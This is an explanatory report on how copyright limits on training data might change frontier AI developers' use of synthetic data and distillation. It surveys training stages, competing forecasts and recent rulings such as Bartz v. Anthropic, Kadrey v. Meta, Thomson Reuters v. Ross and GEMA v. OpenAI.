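# Would legal limits on training data push frontier AI developers toward synthetic data and distillation?

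## Where training data comes from and what the law can restrict

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Most of that writing, including most of the public web, is copyrighted, because copyright covers a blog post or news story as soon as the author writes it, without registration. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, have mostly copied it without permission, and owners have asked courts and legislatures to stop them. If the owners succeed, developers will need other text, which could include text that the models themselves produce.

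Developers measure text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks that the model handles as single items. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens equal about seven and a half million such novels.

### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, and each stage uses different data. Commercial developers seldom publish the details because they want to keep a competitive edge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents a family of six models in unusual detail. The largest competes with other open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) but not with the best closed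 ones, so the paper is only a guide to frontier practice.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token across a huge general corpus. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Its web collection draws on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of pages, and on Wikipedia, patents, legal texts, scientific papers and old books. Other recent models use similar amounts. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a corpus of 25 trillion for NVIDIA's model.

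Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on more carefully selected data. K2-Horizon used about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of models using software tools over many steps. This stage has no standard size. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives 65.4 billion for the larger of its two models, less than a twentieth of K2-Horizon's figure.

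Post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a usable product, has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens of these demonstrations for its largest model, most of them generated by other companies' models, and NVIDIA also describes this kind of data as mostly synthetic. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model writes the attempts.

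The K2 Team's version of reinforcement learning goes like this. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, say 32. A verifier, which may be a program or another model acting as judge, gives attempt *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The training code then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It discards any group of attempts with equal scores, since none of them is above or below average. The outside input is tiny by the standards of pretraining: 5,600 tasks for office-type work, 7,500 for reasoning, and 15,000 prompts for following instructions. But the model generates a lot of text in response. One update for office work uses 2,048 attempts of around 30,000 tokens each, or about sixty million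 tokens.

A copyright limit therefore covers the most material in pretraining and the least in reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning still uses some human material. The K2 Team built its office tasks partly from PDF, Word and Excel files it found in public code repositories, and some of its reasoning tasks from scientific papers.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to make post-training less labour-intensive. Developers now also pretrain on trillions of synthetic tokens. The K2 Team counts about 10 trillion in the pretraining data for its model family. These tokens come in three kinds, which differ in how much they draw on a human source.

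Rephrasing stays closest to the source: a model rewrites an existing document into cleaner or more varied text. Suppose a local history page contains this (invented) passage:

> In 1987 engineers found rust in two girders of the Harbour Street bridge, and the council closed it to lorries. It reopened to them the next spring with a limit of 7.5 tonnes.

A rephrasing model might turn it into a paragraph for a textbook:

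Corrosion can take a bridge out of use long before it falls down. Harbour Street bridge closed to lorries in 1987, when an inspection found rust in two girders. It reopened the following spring to lorries of 7.5 tonnes or less.

A second pass could turn the rephrased page into a question about whether a ten-tonne lorry was allowed to cross the bridge in the summer of 1988. The answer is no, because the bridge had reopened that spring with a limit of 7.5 tonnes. Both steps keep the facts but very little of the wording, which matters legally because copyright protects wording and not facts. However, somebody had to copy the original page to feed it to the rephrasing model.

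DatologyAI, a data curation company, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's training data, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the company found that a rephrasing model with 8 billion parameters did only marginally better than one with 3 billion. If that is right, the knowledge in rephrased text comes mainly from the source document, and the model supplies the form.

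Generation from seed text moves further from the original. The model writes a new document using seed text, the human-written material from which a developer generates synthetic data. The K2 Team took questions from Quora and from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, and had a model write follow-ups until it had about 6 million questions. For each question, a search tool fetched eight documents from the team's own corpus, and a model drew on them to write a text in an assigned form, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan. This produced 3.18 trillion tokens. The number of seeds can also be small. *It's All Training* (2026) generates its dataset from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

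To generate programming exercises, the K2 Team gave the model a known algorithm and 20 to 30 lines of real code as inspiration. The model ended 73% of the resulting tasks with "Good luck!", a phrase the team then removed. This example was harmless, but repetition in model-written text is a serious problem, and it adds to the worry about model collapse (the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models).

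The remaining kind consists of solutions to problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A model attempts a problem, and a verifier such as a unit test or a proof checker filters out incorrect attempts. For one dataset, the K2 Team gave a model writing tasks with conditions that code could check, such as the number of paragraphs or keywords to include or avoid. The team kept only the responses that met every condition, which left 8.6 million documents.

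Verifiers checked little of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, though textbook accounts make them sound essential. The team generated reasoned solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems without checking them against reference answers, and did not run the generated code either. It argues that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that the loss of variety from discarding it outweighs the gain in accuracy. The team's models do well on mathematics benchmarks, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that keeping unchecked solutions caused the results.

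### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It overlaps heavily with synthetic data. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as the special case in which the data comes from a stronger model whose abilities the developer wants to transfer. By that definition, a small model that rephrases web pages hardly counts as a teacher.

How distillation works depends on how much of the teacher model the developer can see. A developer with full access knows the probability *q*ₜ that the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position *t* in a text. Training then pulls the student model's probabilities *p*ₜ towards the teacher's by reducing the sum over positions of D(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ), where D measures how far apart two distributions are. A developer who can only send questions to a commercial service sees just the token *y*ₜ that the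 teacher produced at each position. Training then reduces the sum of −log *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ), the same quantity that a model minimises when it trains on a newspaper article. Distillation from text is therefore ordinary training on machine-written text, and the developer needs only the teacher's answers to do it.

The important distinction is therefore who owns the teacher. Own-teacher distillation uses a model the developer owns, while rival-teacher distillation uses another company's model, with or without that company's permission. Real projects mix the two. Solar Open's developers, for example, generated reasoning data with Solar Pro 2, from their own model family, and with several permissively licensed outside models. *K2-Horizon* names only other organisations' open models as teachers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

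Lineage can be less clear than such a list suggests. The K2 Team had to filter its data because many of the models it used to generate that data call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. They may have learned this through distillation or from the many chatbot transcripts on the web.

### Five points at which the law can act

A court or legislature can intervene in at least five places to restrict training on copyrighted data, and these interventions push developers in different directions. People often speak of them as one rule, "banning training on copyrighted data."

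One thing the law can restrict is how developers obtain the text they train on, whether by crawling websites, buying and scanning printed books, or downloading from a pirate library. It can punish an unlawful download regardless of what the developer does with the file afterwards. A developer who faces only this restriction can buy copies and train as before, so it has little reason to switch to synthetic text.

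The second is training itself, which involves making further copies inside the developer's computers. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. Judges decide case by case, usually after the copying, so a developer may train for years before it learns whether it was allowed to. US judges have not all agreed so far. The European Union and Japan instead have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, which allow people to copy works for computational analysis. The EU's 2019 copyright directive extends this to commercial users who have lawful access to the work, unless the owner has opted out. Japan's statute has no opt-out, but its exception does not cover uses that would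 unreasonably harm the owner.

Even where training is lawful, a copyright owner can object if the model's output reproduces a protected passage. Developers can block such passages with filters. They can also train on rephrased text, since a model is unlikely to reproduce wording it never encountered. This gives them a direct legal reason to use synthetic data.

Contracts can restrict training data independently of copyright. A website's terms may forbid scraping, and several frontier developers' terms forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing one. A dataset can also carry licence conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that used one of NVIDIA's synthetic datasets, notes that any publicly released model trained on that dataset becomes subject to the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models wrote much of it. The K2 Team used the same dataset but removed the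 outputs of one large Qwen model, and removed outputs of Meta's Llama from another collection. Licence terms could explain these removals, particularly as the team wanted to release its own models for almost any use, but so could quality. Contract law mostly discourages distillation from rivals' models, whereas a limit on human text would encourage it.

Finally, a court can impose remedies on a finished model: damages, an order to stop offering it, or in the extreme case its destruction. If existing models stay lawful, a developer can use an old model, trained on texts that are now restricted, to generate substitute data for a new one. The developer loses this option, as well as the texts, if the remedies extend to the old model.

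### The counterfactual question

The number of synthetic tokens is rising for reasons that would remain even without copyright law, so an increase after a ruling would not by itself show that the law caused it. The K2 Team generated reasoning text because the web contains little of it. DatologyAI begins its case for rephrasing with the shortage of good web pages. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection in which the median year for exhausting the stock of public human text is 2028.

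So the question is how much more synthetic data and distillation developers would use in a given future year with the legal limit than without it, all else being equal.

The synthetic share of a developer's training data can rise even if the developer adds no synthetic data. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion human tokens and 10 trillion synthetic ones, and a new rule removes 3 trillion of the human tokens. If the developer does nothing in response, its synthetic share rises from 50% to 59%. Answering this report's question therefore requires the quantity of synthetic data as well as its share. It also requires separate figures for distillation from a developer's own models and from competitors' models, because a rule that stops a company from learning from a competitor's model may lead it to distill from its own instead.

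## What people expect legal limits to do

Forecasts of how developers would respond to a legal limit fall into five groups. Developers might generate replacement text with their own models (substitution), fall behind because nothing can replace the human text (dependence), or buy licences (payment). They might carry on much as they would have anyway (little effect), or the work might move to places the limit doesn't cover (displacement).

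Most people making these forecasts want to influence a decision, often in the New York litigation in which news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI over its training data. They argue about whether a limit would be harmful or affordable, and seldom about how much synthetic data developers would use. Some forecasts therefore have gaps that their supporters didn't need to fill to make their case.

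### Substitution

A developer that trains on other people's work without permission may owe enormous damages, and it can't be sure that fair use will protect it. *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (Lee, 2025) argues that the developer could in theory avoid this problem by training on text, images and sound that a model generated. Lee, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, also expects synthetic data to spread because it is cheap, comes in any quantity and can carry accurate labels from the start. The article cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as believing that developers can build more powerful models this way without relying on copyrighted material. It also cites Synthesis AI, which sells synthetic images and has advertised them as a way to avoid infringement.

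Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, see the same move to synthetic data as a danger. To win an infringement case, a copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the disputed output is substantially similar to it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a novel, filters the model's outputs to remove recognisable passages, trains a new model on what is left, and repeats the process. The novelist, if she sued over the latest model, would have to trace her book through every generation using records that only the developer holds.

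Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering", though they don't show that any developer has set out to do it. If it works, a developer gains from synthetic data even when it has plenty of human text, because each generation makes copying harder to prove. Their proposed remedy would remove much of that gain. Once a court had found the original model's training unlawful, it would presume that models derived mainly from that model's outputs were tainted too, and their developers would have to prove otherwise.

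Developers can therefore substitute generated text only if the law treats it more leniently than the human text used to produce it. Lee doubts that the law always will. If a model only rotates the aeroplane in a copyrighted photograph by ninety degrees, the new image may infringe, and so may a model trained on it. The developer also needs a capable model that it can still lawfully use to generate text, and that text must be good enough to replace what the developer lost and cost less than a licence.

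### Dependence

All synthetic data is ultimately based on real data, as Lee acknowledges. If developers lose the human text, they may be unable to generate a good replacement, and their models would improve more slowly. A legal limit could even reduce the amount of synthetic data. Most of DatologyAI's synthetic text for Trinity Large was rephrased web pages, and a rule against copying those pages would also prevent developers from making the rephrased versions.

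The US government has endorsed the view that limits would slow development. On 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court in the OpenAI litigation to treat training as fair use (*Statement of Interest of the United States*, 2026). Albanese (2026) called the intervention "highly unusual" in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*.

The statement makes several policy arguments alongside its legal ones:

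- Language models already help scientists make breakthroughs and help people write and publish, so constraining their development would hold back science, creative work and the economy.
- The armed forces and intelligence agencies need good AI. Rules that make it harder to build in the United States would give an advantage to foreign adversaries who don't face them.
- Perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, which would leave them with an oligopoly.
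- The fees would go disproportionately to long-established media companies, because they have published so much. Without such fees, language models could help smaller publications compete with them.

These arguments support a fairly modest forecast. In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. It says only that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. It also notes that the President has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, without settling when a developer should need a licence. The department never mentions synthetic data in the statement, so it gives no reason to doubt that developers could generate what they couldn't license.

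People in the industry make similar predictions. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, says that if OpenAI lost on fair use, it might have to pay for future uses of the material, which could delay or restrict AI development. In his 2025 letter *A Major Risk to AI Development Just Decreased*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, named three threats to AI progress: regulation that severely impedes access to data, regulation that stifles innovation in the name of safety, and the loss of advanced chips.

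The department left open whether developers could simply pay. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that they could not. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, starts from the value of a single work. One book or social media post adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so it isn't worth the cost of finding the owner and negotiating. Deals make sense only with the owners of large collections, and those owners don't have enough text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. (That figure already assumes that the newspaper publishes the equivalent of a 100,000-word novel every day.)

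Sag also rejects a collecting society for AI. The American society ASCAP licenses public performances of music for many songwriters and publishers. It can divide the money because it has data on what people play, and its minimum payment is $100 by cheque or $1 by direct deposit. Nobody can reliably tell which texts in a training corpus shaped a model's answers, so a similar society for language models could do little better than split its income equally. If developers paid in $1 billion a year and 100 million people had a claim, each would get $10, before the society had spent anything on finding them. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, concludes that licensing can sometimes work for millions of rights but not for billions.

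In the essay, Sag argues that licensing deals do almost nothing to solve the problem "if access to web-scale data is truly necessary" for the most capable models, but doesn't consider whether synthetic data could make that access unnecessary. The full forecast of dependence has to be assembled from Sag on licences, Lee on the human origins of synthetic data, and the Justice Department on the harm from delay. The forecast fails if developers can train well on much less human text, if a modest amount of lawful seed text can yield enough synthetic data, or if the limit doesn't cover most of the web.

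### Payment

Copyright owners reply that a market for training data already exists. In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, told the court in the OpenAI litigation that there are "robust licensing markets" for AI training. Most of the individual deals it cites for this cover music or images. It also cites two news publishers' deals, Axel Springer's with OpenAI and the New York Times's with Amazon.

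*Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) makes the case for text in more detail. Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, considers only whether developers could license professional writing, not blog posts or forum threads. The number of contracts looks manageable. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that large developers reportedly used for training, holds about 190,000. Licences with fifteen news groups would cover about 10% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, an open imitation of one of OpenAI's early datasets.

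Stratton also thinks that the large developers can afford licences. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024. Even the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes compulsory licensing, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to pay, although start-ups could not. Internet radio and music streaming services had earlier said they couldn't afford licences, but they bought them and did well.

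Stratton argues that developers have not licensed more data already because licences weaken their legal defence. Judges who weigh fair use consider harm to the owner's market, and a working market in training licences is evidence of that harm. If developers have been holding back for this reason, the number of existing deals understates how many they would sign after losing in court. This is probably the best argument that legal limits would lead developers to pay for data, because it explains why there are few deals now without assuming that licensing is impossible.

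Stratton also argues that if some owners refuse to sell, developers can do without them, and Meta has described training data as "highly substitutable". This argument helps publishers less than it appears to, because a developer that can do without any particular publisher's books can also leave them out when the publisher asks for money.

Stratton and Sag disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that developers can make deals with large owners. Stratton leaves open how to license the rest of the web, and Sag thinks nobody can. But they differ over what the existing deals show. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't establish a broader market. Reddit, for example, has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts, but it doesn't own the copyright in them and couldn't have sued for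 infringement.

Some people in publishing are doubtful too. In *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, Woahn (2026) expects publishers to earn no lasting income from training. Woahn, whose company Cashmere.io helps publishers earn money from AI, sees more promise in charging when a model uses a text to solve a customer's problem. Publishers could then earn good money from AI companies even if those companies still didn't pay for most of their training data.

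Developers would pay for training text on a large scale only if the law required them to pay for text they wanted, they could find the owners, and the price was lower than the cost of generating text instead or going without.

### Little effect

A limit might also change very little, because developers are moving towards synthetic data anyway. In April 2024, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicted in the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Synthetic Data in AI* that the New York Times lawsuit "will not matter much" to further scaling by the frontier developers. He argued that they were already collecting most of the good public text, and that practically everyone who built language models used synthetic data in some way. Microsoft's small Phi models, for instance, relied heavily on textbooks and code examples that larger models had written. If synthetic data kept working, computing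 power and energy would limit progress, rather than a shortage of newspaper archives.

Ball accepted that model collapse was real but expected text from better models to do less damage. The original experiment used a model with only 125 million parameters, while the frontier models of the time had hundreds of billions or more.

This prediction is about capability, meaning that developers would keep improving their models despite the limit. They might do so by generating more text, so the prediction is compatible with substitution. For this report's question, "little effect" has to mean that a limit would barely change the amount of synthetic data. That claim rests more on what developers do than on any published argument. The K2 Team and DatologyAI turned to synthetic data because suitable human text was scarce. Ng says that friends who train large models invent new ways to generate synthetic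 data as part of their everyday work. Reinforcement learning also leads developers to produce synthetic data, because it turns a small set of tasks into a lot of model-written text.

All this explains why synthetic data is growing, but a legal limit could still add to that growth. A developer that already uses synthetic data everywhere it helps has little reason to use more after a ruling. But another might have kept synthetic data to half of its training data only because human text was free, and it would generate more if that text became expensive.

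The forecast also assumes that no court orders developers to destroy the text they have already collected or the models they have already trained.

### Displacement

Copyright law is national, and copying done in Japan generally falls under Japanese law. A developer facing a strict rule at home might therefore train its models in Japan, or it might stay and lose ground to foreign companies that the rule doesn't cover.

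Supporters of this forecast mostly worry about foreign companies. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that compulsory licensing would help competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". OpenAI similarly argued to the Trump administration in 2025 that the United States needed to treat training as fair use to keep its edge over China, TechSpot reported. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveys AI practitioners and the public, explains that if one country requires permission for all training data, companies in countries with looser rules can use much more of it.

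The further claim that American developers would move their own training abroad is an inference from the differences between national laws. The Justice Department doesn't predict it.

A government can give developers less reason to move by applying its rules where a model is sold instead of where it is trained. The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU's AI Act applies copyright obligations to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the training happened. Training in Japan therefore doesn't exempt a developer that sells in Europe. If the US adopted a similar rule, moving training abroad would be a way around it mainly for companies willing to give up American customers.

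Displacement could also increase distillation. If foreign companies trained on text that American ones could not legally use, and then released their models, American developers could train on those models' outputs. This rival-teacher distillation would give them synthetic data derived from the restricted text. Developers already use foreign models as teachers. The K2 Team's teachers, for example, included models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot.

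Displacement can happen on a large scale only if the strict rule does not apply abroad and other countries keep looser ones. The foreign rival or host country also needs enough chips, electricity and skilled engineers to train frontier models, because access to more text helps little without them.

### The questions that divide the forecasts

Several of these forecasts could be right at once, for different kinds of text or different companies. A developer might generate its own mathematics problems, license a news archive and drop most personal blogs from its training data. The most common response will depend on the answers to five questions.

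1. Does the law bind? A rule that governs only how developers obtain their copies would put little pressure on them. A rule that covers training itself matters far more, provided that it also reaches models trained abroad.

2. Does synthetic data degrade the models trained on it? If it does so unavoidably, substitution fails. The forecast of little effect is in trouble too, because developers would be heading for the same problem without any change in the law.

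3. How much human text can synthetic data replace? A model can write endless practice problems in algebra, but it can't report yesterday's council meeting unless somebody supplies the facts. The larger the irreplaceable part, the stronger the case for dependence or payment.

4. Is synthetic data legally clean? A developer gains little protection from generated text if courts trace liability back to the seed text or to the model that wrote it. The answer may differ between a close rephrasing of one article and a solution to a new problem.

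5. What does licensed data cost? Developers will compare the price with the cost of generating text and with the value of the text to the finished model. Sag's objection is mainly about the cost of reaching millions of small owners, so low prices from large publishers wouldn't answer it.

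## What courts and governments have decided, and four possible outcomes

It is still unclear whether copyright law will restrict frontier developers in the United States, where most of them are based. Two trial judges have ruled that training a language model on books without permission was fair use, though one of them did so reluctantly. An appeals court has rejected fair use for a legal search tool that did not generate text. By mid-November 2026, no US appeals court had decided whether fair use covers training a generative model, which produces new text or images.

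Courts still have many more cases to decide. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 copyright suits against AI companies as of 29 August.

### Two rulings about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had also bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled separately on each thing Anthropic had done:

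- Training Claude on the books was fair use. Alsup found it highly transformative, the legal term for a use that gives the work a new purpose or character. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.
- Scanning the printed books that Anthropic had bought was fair use too.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic trained on some of them later.

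Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic did not have to destroy any model, and it got no licence for future training because the settlement covers only what it had already done.

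Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the company's Llama models. But Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had failed to present the evidence that might have proved it. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria's view was that such training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because of "poor lawyering".

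The authors lacked evidence on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. Chhabria considered three ways Llama might cause such harm. First, it might reproduce their books, but nobody had got it to produce more than about fifty words of any of them. Second, it might cost the authors licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one, and that was the question before the court. Alsup had also rejected the argument.

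The remaining possibility is market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding their market, even when it copies no particular work. Suppose a model trains on ten thousand romance novels and its users then publish a hundred thousand new ones. The original novelists sell fewer copies, even if the new books repeat none of their sentences. Chhabria thought this argument would often win if authors backed it with evidence. Alsup had already dismissed a similar complaint, comparing it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write could create competition for established authors.

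Alsup's objection is a serious one, because copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. Chhabria answered that no child can learn from a book and then produce thousands of competing works. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took a position on dilution close to Chhabria's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that, in the same report, the Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to.

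The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirate library as a separate wrong, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, so the fair use defence could cover them too. Even the basic principle that developers must obtain their copies lawfully therefore rests on one trial judge's ruling and an expensive settlement.

### The appeals court's ruling in Ross

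On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to look up court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from public court decisions. It trained the tool on practice questions that contractors had based on the headnotes.

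Writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that copyright protected Westlaw's headnotes and that Ross's use of 2,243 of them was not fair use, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross advertised its tool as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

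Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only to train software and never showed them to customers. The judges focused on the product built from that training and found the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The same test could produce mixed results for a chatbot trained on news articles, because answering questions about this morning's news serves much the same purpose as a newspaper, while writing a spreadsheet formula serves a completely different one.

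The Third Circuit also disagreed with the California judges about licence fees. Mills quotes the opinion as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI products on the headnotes, and the Third Circuit did not think the absence of outside buyers disproved a market. The trial judge had also counted potential sales of training data. According to the law firm Debevoise (2025), that judge found that two fair use factors favoured each side and let the fourth factor decide.

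Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but this is too broad because Ross also competed directly with Westlaw. OpenAI doesn't necessarily need a licence for a poem just because another poet has sold one.

The Copyright Alliance and the Authors Alliance, which back opposite sides in the OpenAI litigation, disagree about the decision. The Copyright Alliance's view is in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

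The opinion gives the merger criticism some support, since it records that Westlaw told its editors generally to follow the court's language. If a headnote mostly repeats a judge's statement of a rule, there may be few other accurate ways to write it. The judges answered that the editors still chose which point to cover and how much background to include. The merger argument matters a good deal for manuals, reference works and other factual text, but it would rarely help a developer that had trained on novels.

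The judges were careful to say that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Third Circuit is not always hostile to fair use. In April 2026 it refused to stop UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, from using copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought that AI developers might benefit from that decision but could find it hard to apply to their own cases.

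*Ross* binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most owners sue elsewhere. The December 2025 update of ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) listed 65 suits, including 31 in northern California, 21 in Manhattan and 3 in Delaware. Judges in California and New York can follow *Ross* if they find it persuasive, but don't have to.

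### The cases still to come

The biggest case is the OpenAI litigation before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, which combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The news publishers alone claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September the parties asked Stein to decide fair use by summary judgment, without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November.

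Stein could give each side part of what it wants. Besides the claims about training, he has let authors pursue claims that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyright and that OpenAI downloaded books from pirate libraries. He could find the training fair and still send the download claims to trial, much as Alsup did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party, proposed a different split. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks the training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. If Stein agrees, OpenAI will have to change how ChatGPT searches the web but won't have to change its training data.

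Several briefs for OpenAI include arguments against the theory of market dilution. Stein's view of that theory may matter more for future training than his view of any single publisher's losses, because authors in almost any genre could use the theory.

A ruling could also come from California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee to decide fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* described Lee as apparently open to Anthropic's defence, but Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called its fair use arguments "slippery"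 at a later hearing.

### Rules outside the United States

Other countries mostly regulate training by statute, though courts are still working out what the statutes mean for language models.

**Japan** is the most permissive of the large jurisdictions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy a work for data analysis or any other purpose besides enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The exception doesn't allow copying that causes unreasonable harm, and in 2024 Japan's cultural affairs agency gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also advised that the exception doesn't cover training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

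**The European Union** allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. If most large publishers opt out, developers need licences for most professional writing but can still use pages whose owners have not opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches in August 2026. The clearest statement that the Act covers training done abroad is in a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force than an article, so developers can dispute it.

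A German court has gone further than the AI Act. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case Germany's music rights society brought over the lyrics to nine songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models' parameters contained copies of the lyrics, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover those copies because memorising a song is not analysing it. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

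The ruling gives developers a reason to stop models from memorising text, which is a narrower task than training without that text. It also raises the possibility that a trained model is itself an infringing copy.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher objected to what Google's chatbot said in answers about one of the publisher's articles. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether training involves reproduction under EU law, whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and when a chatbot's provider is responsible for its answers. The Court's interpretation will bind judges in every member state, so it could confirm or reject the approach taken in Munich.

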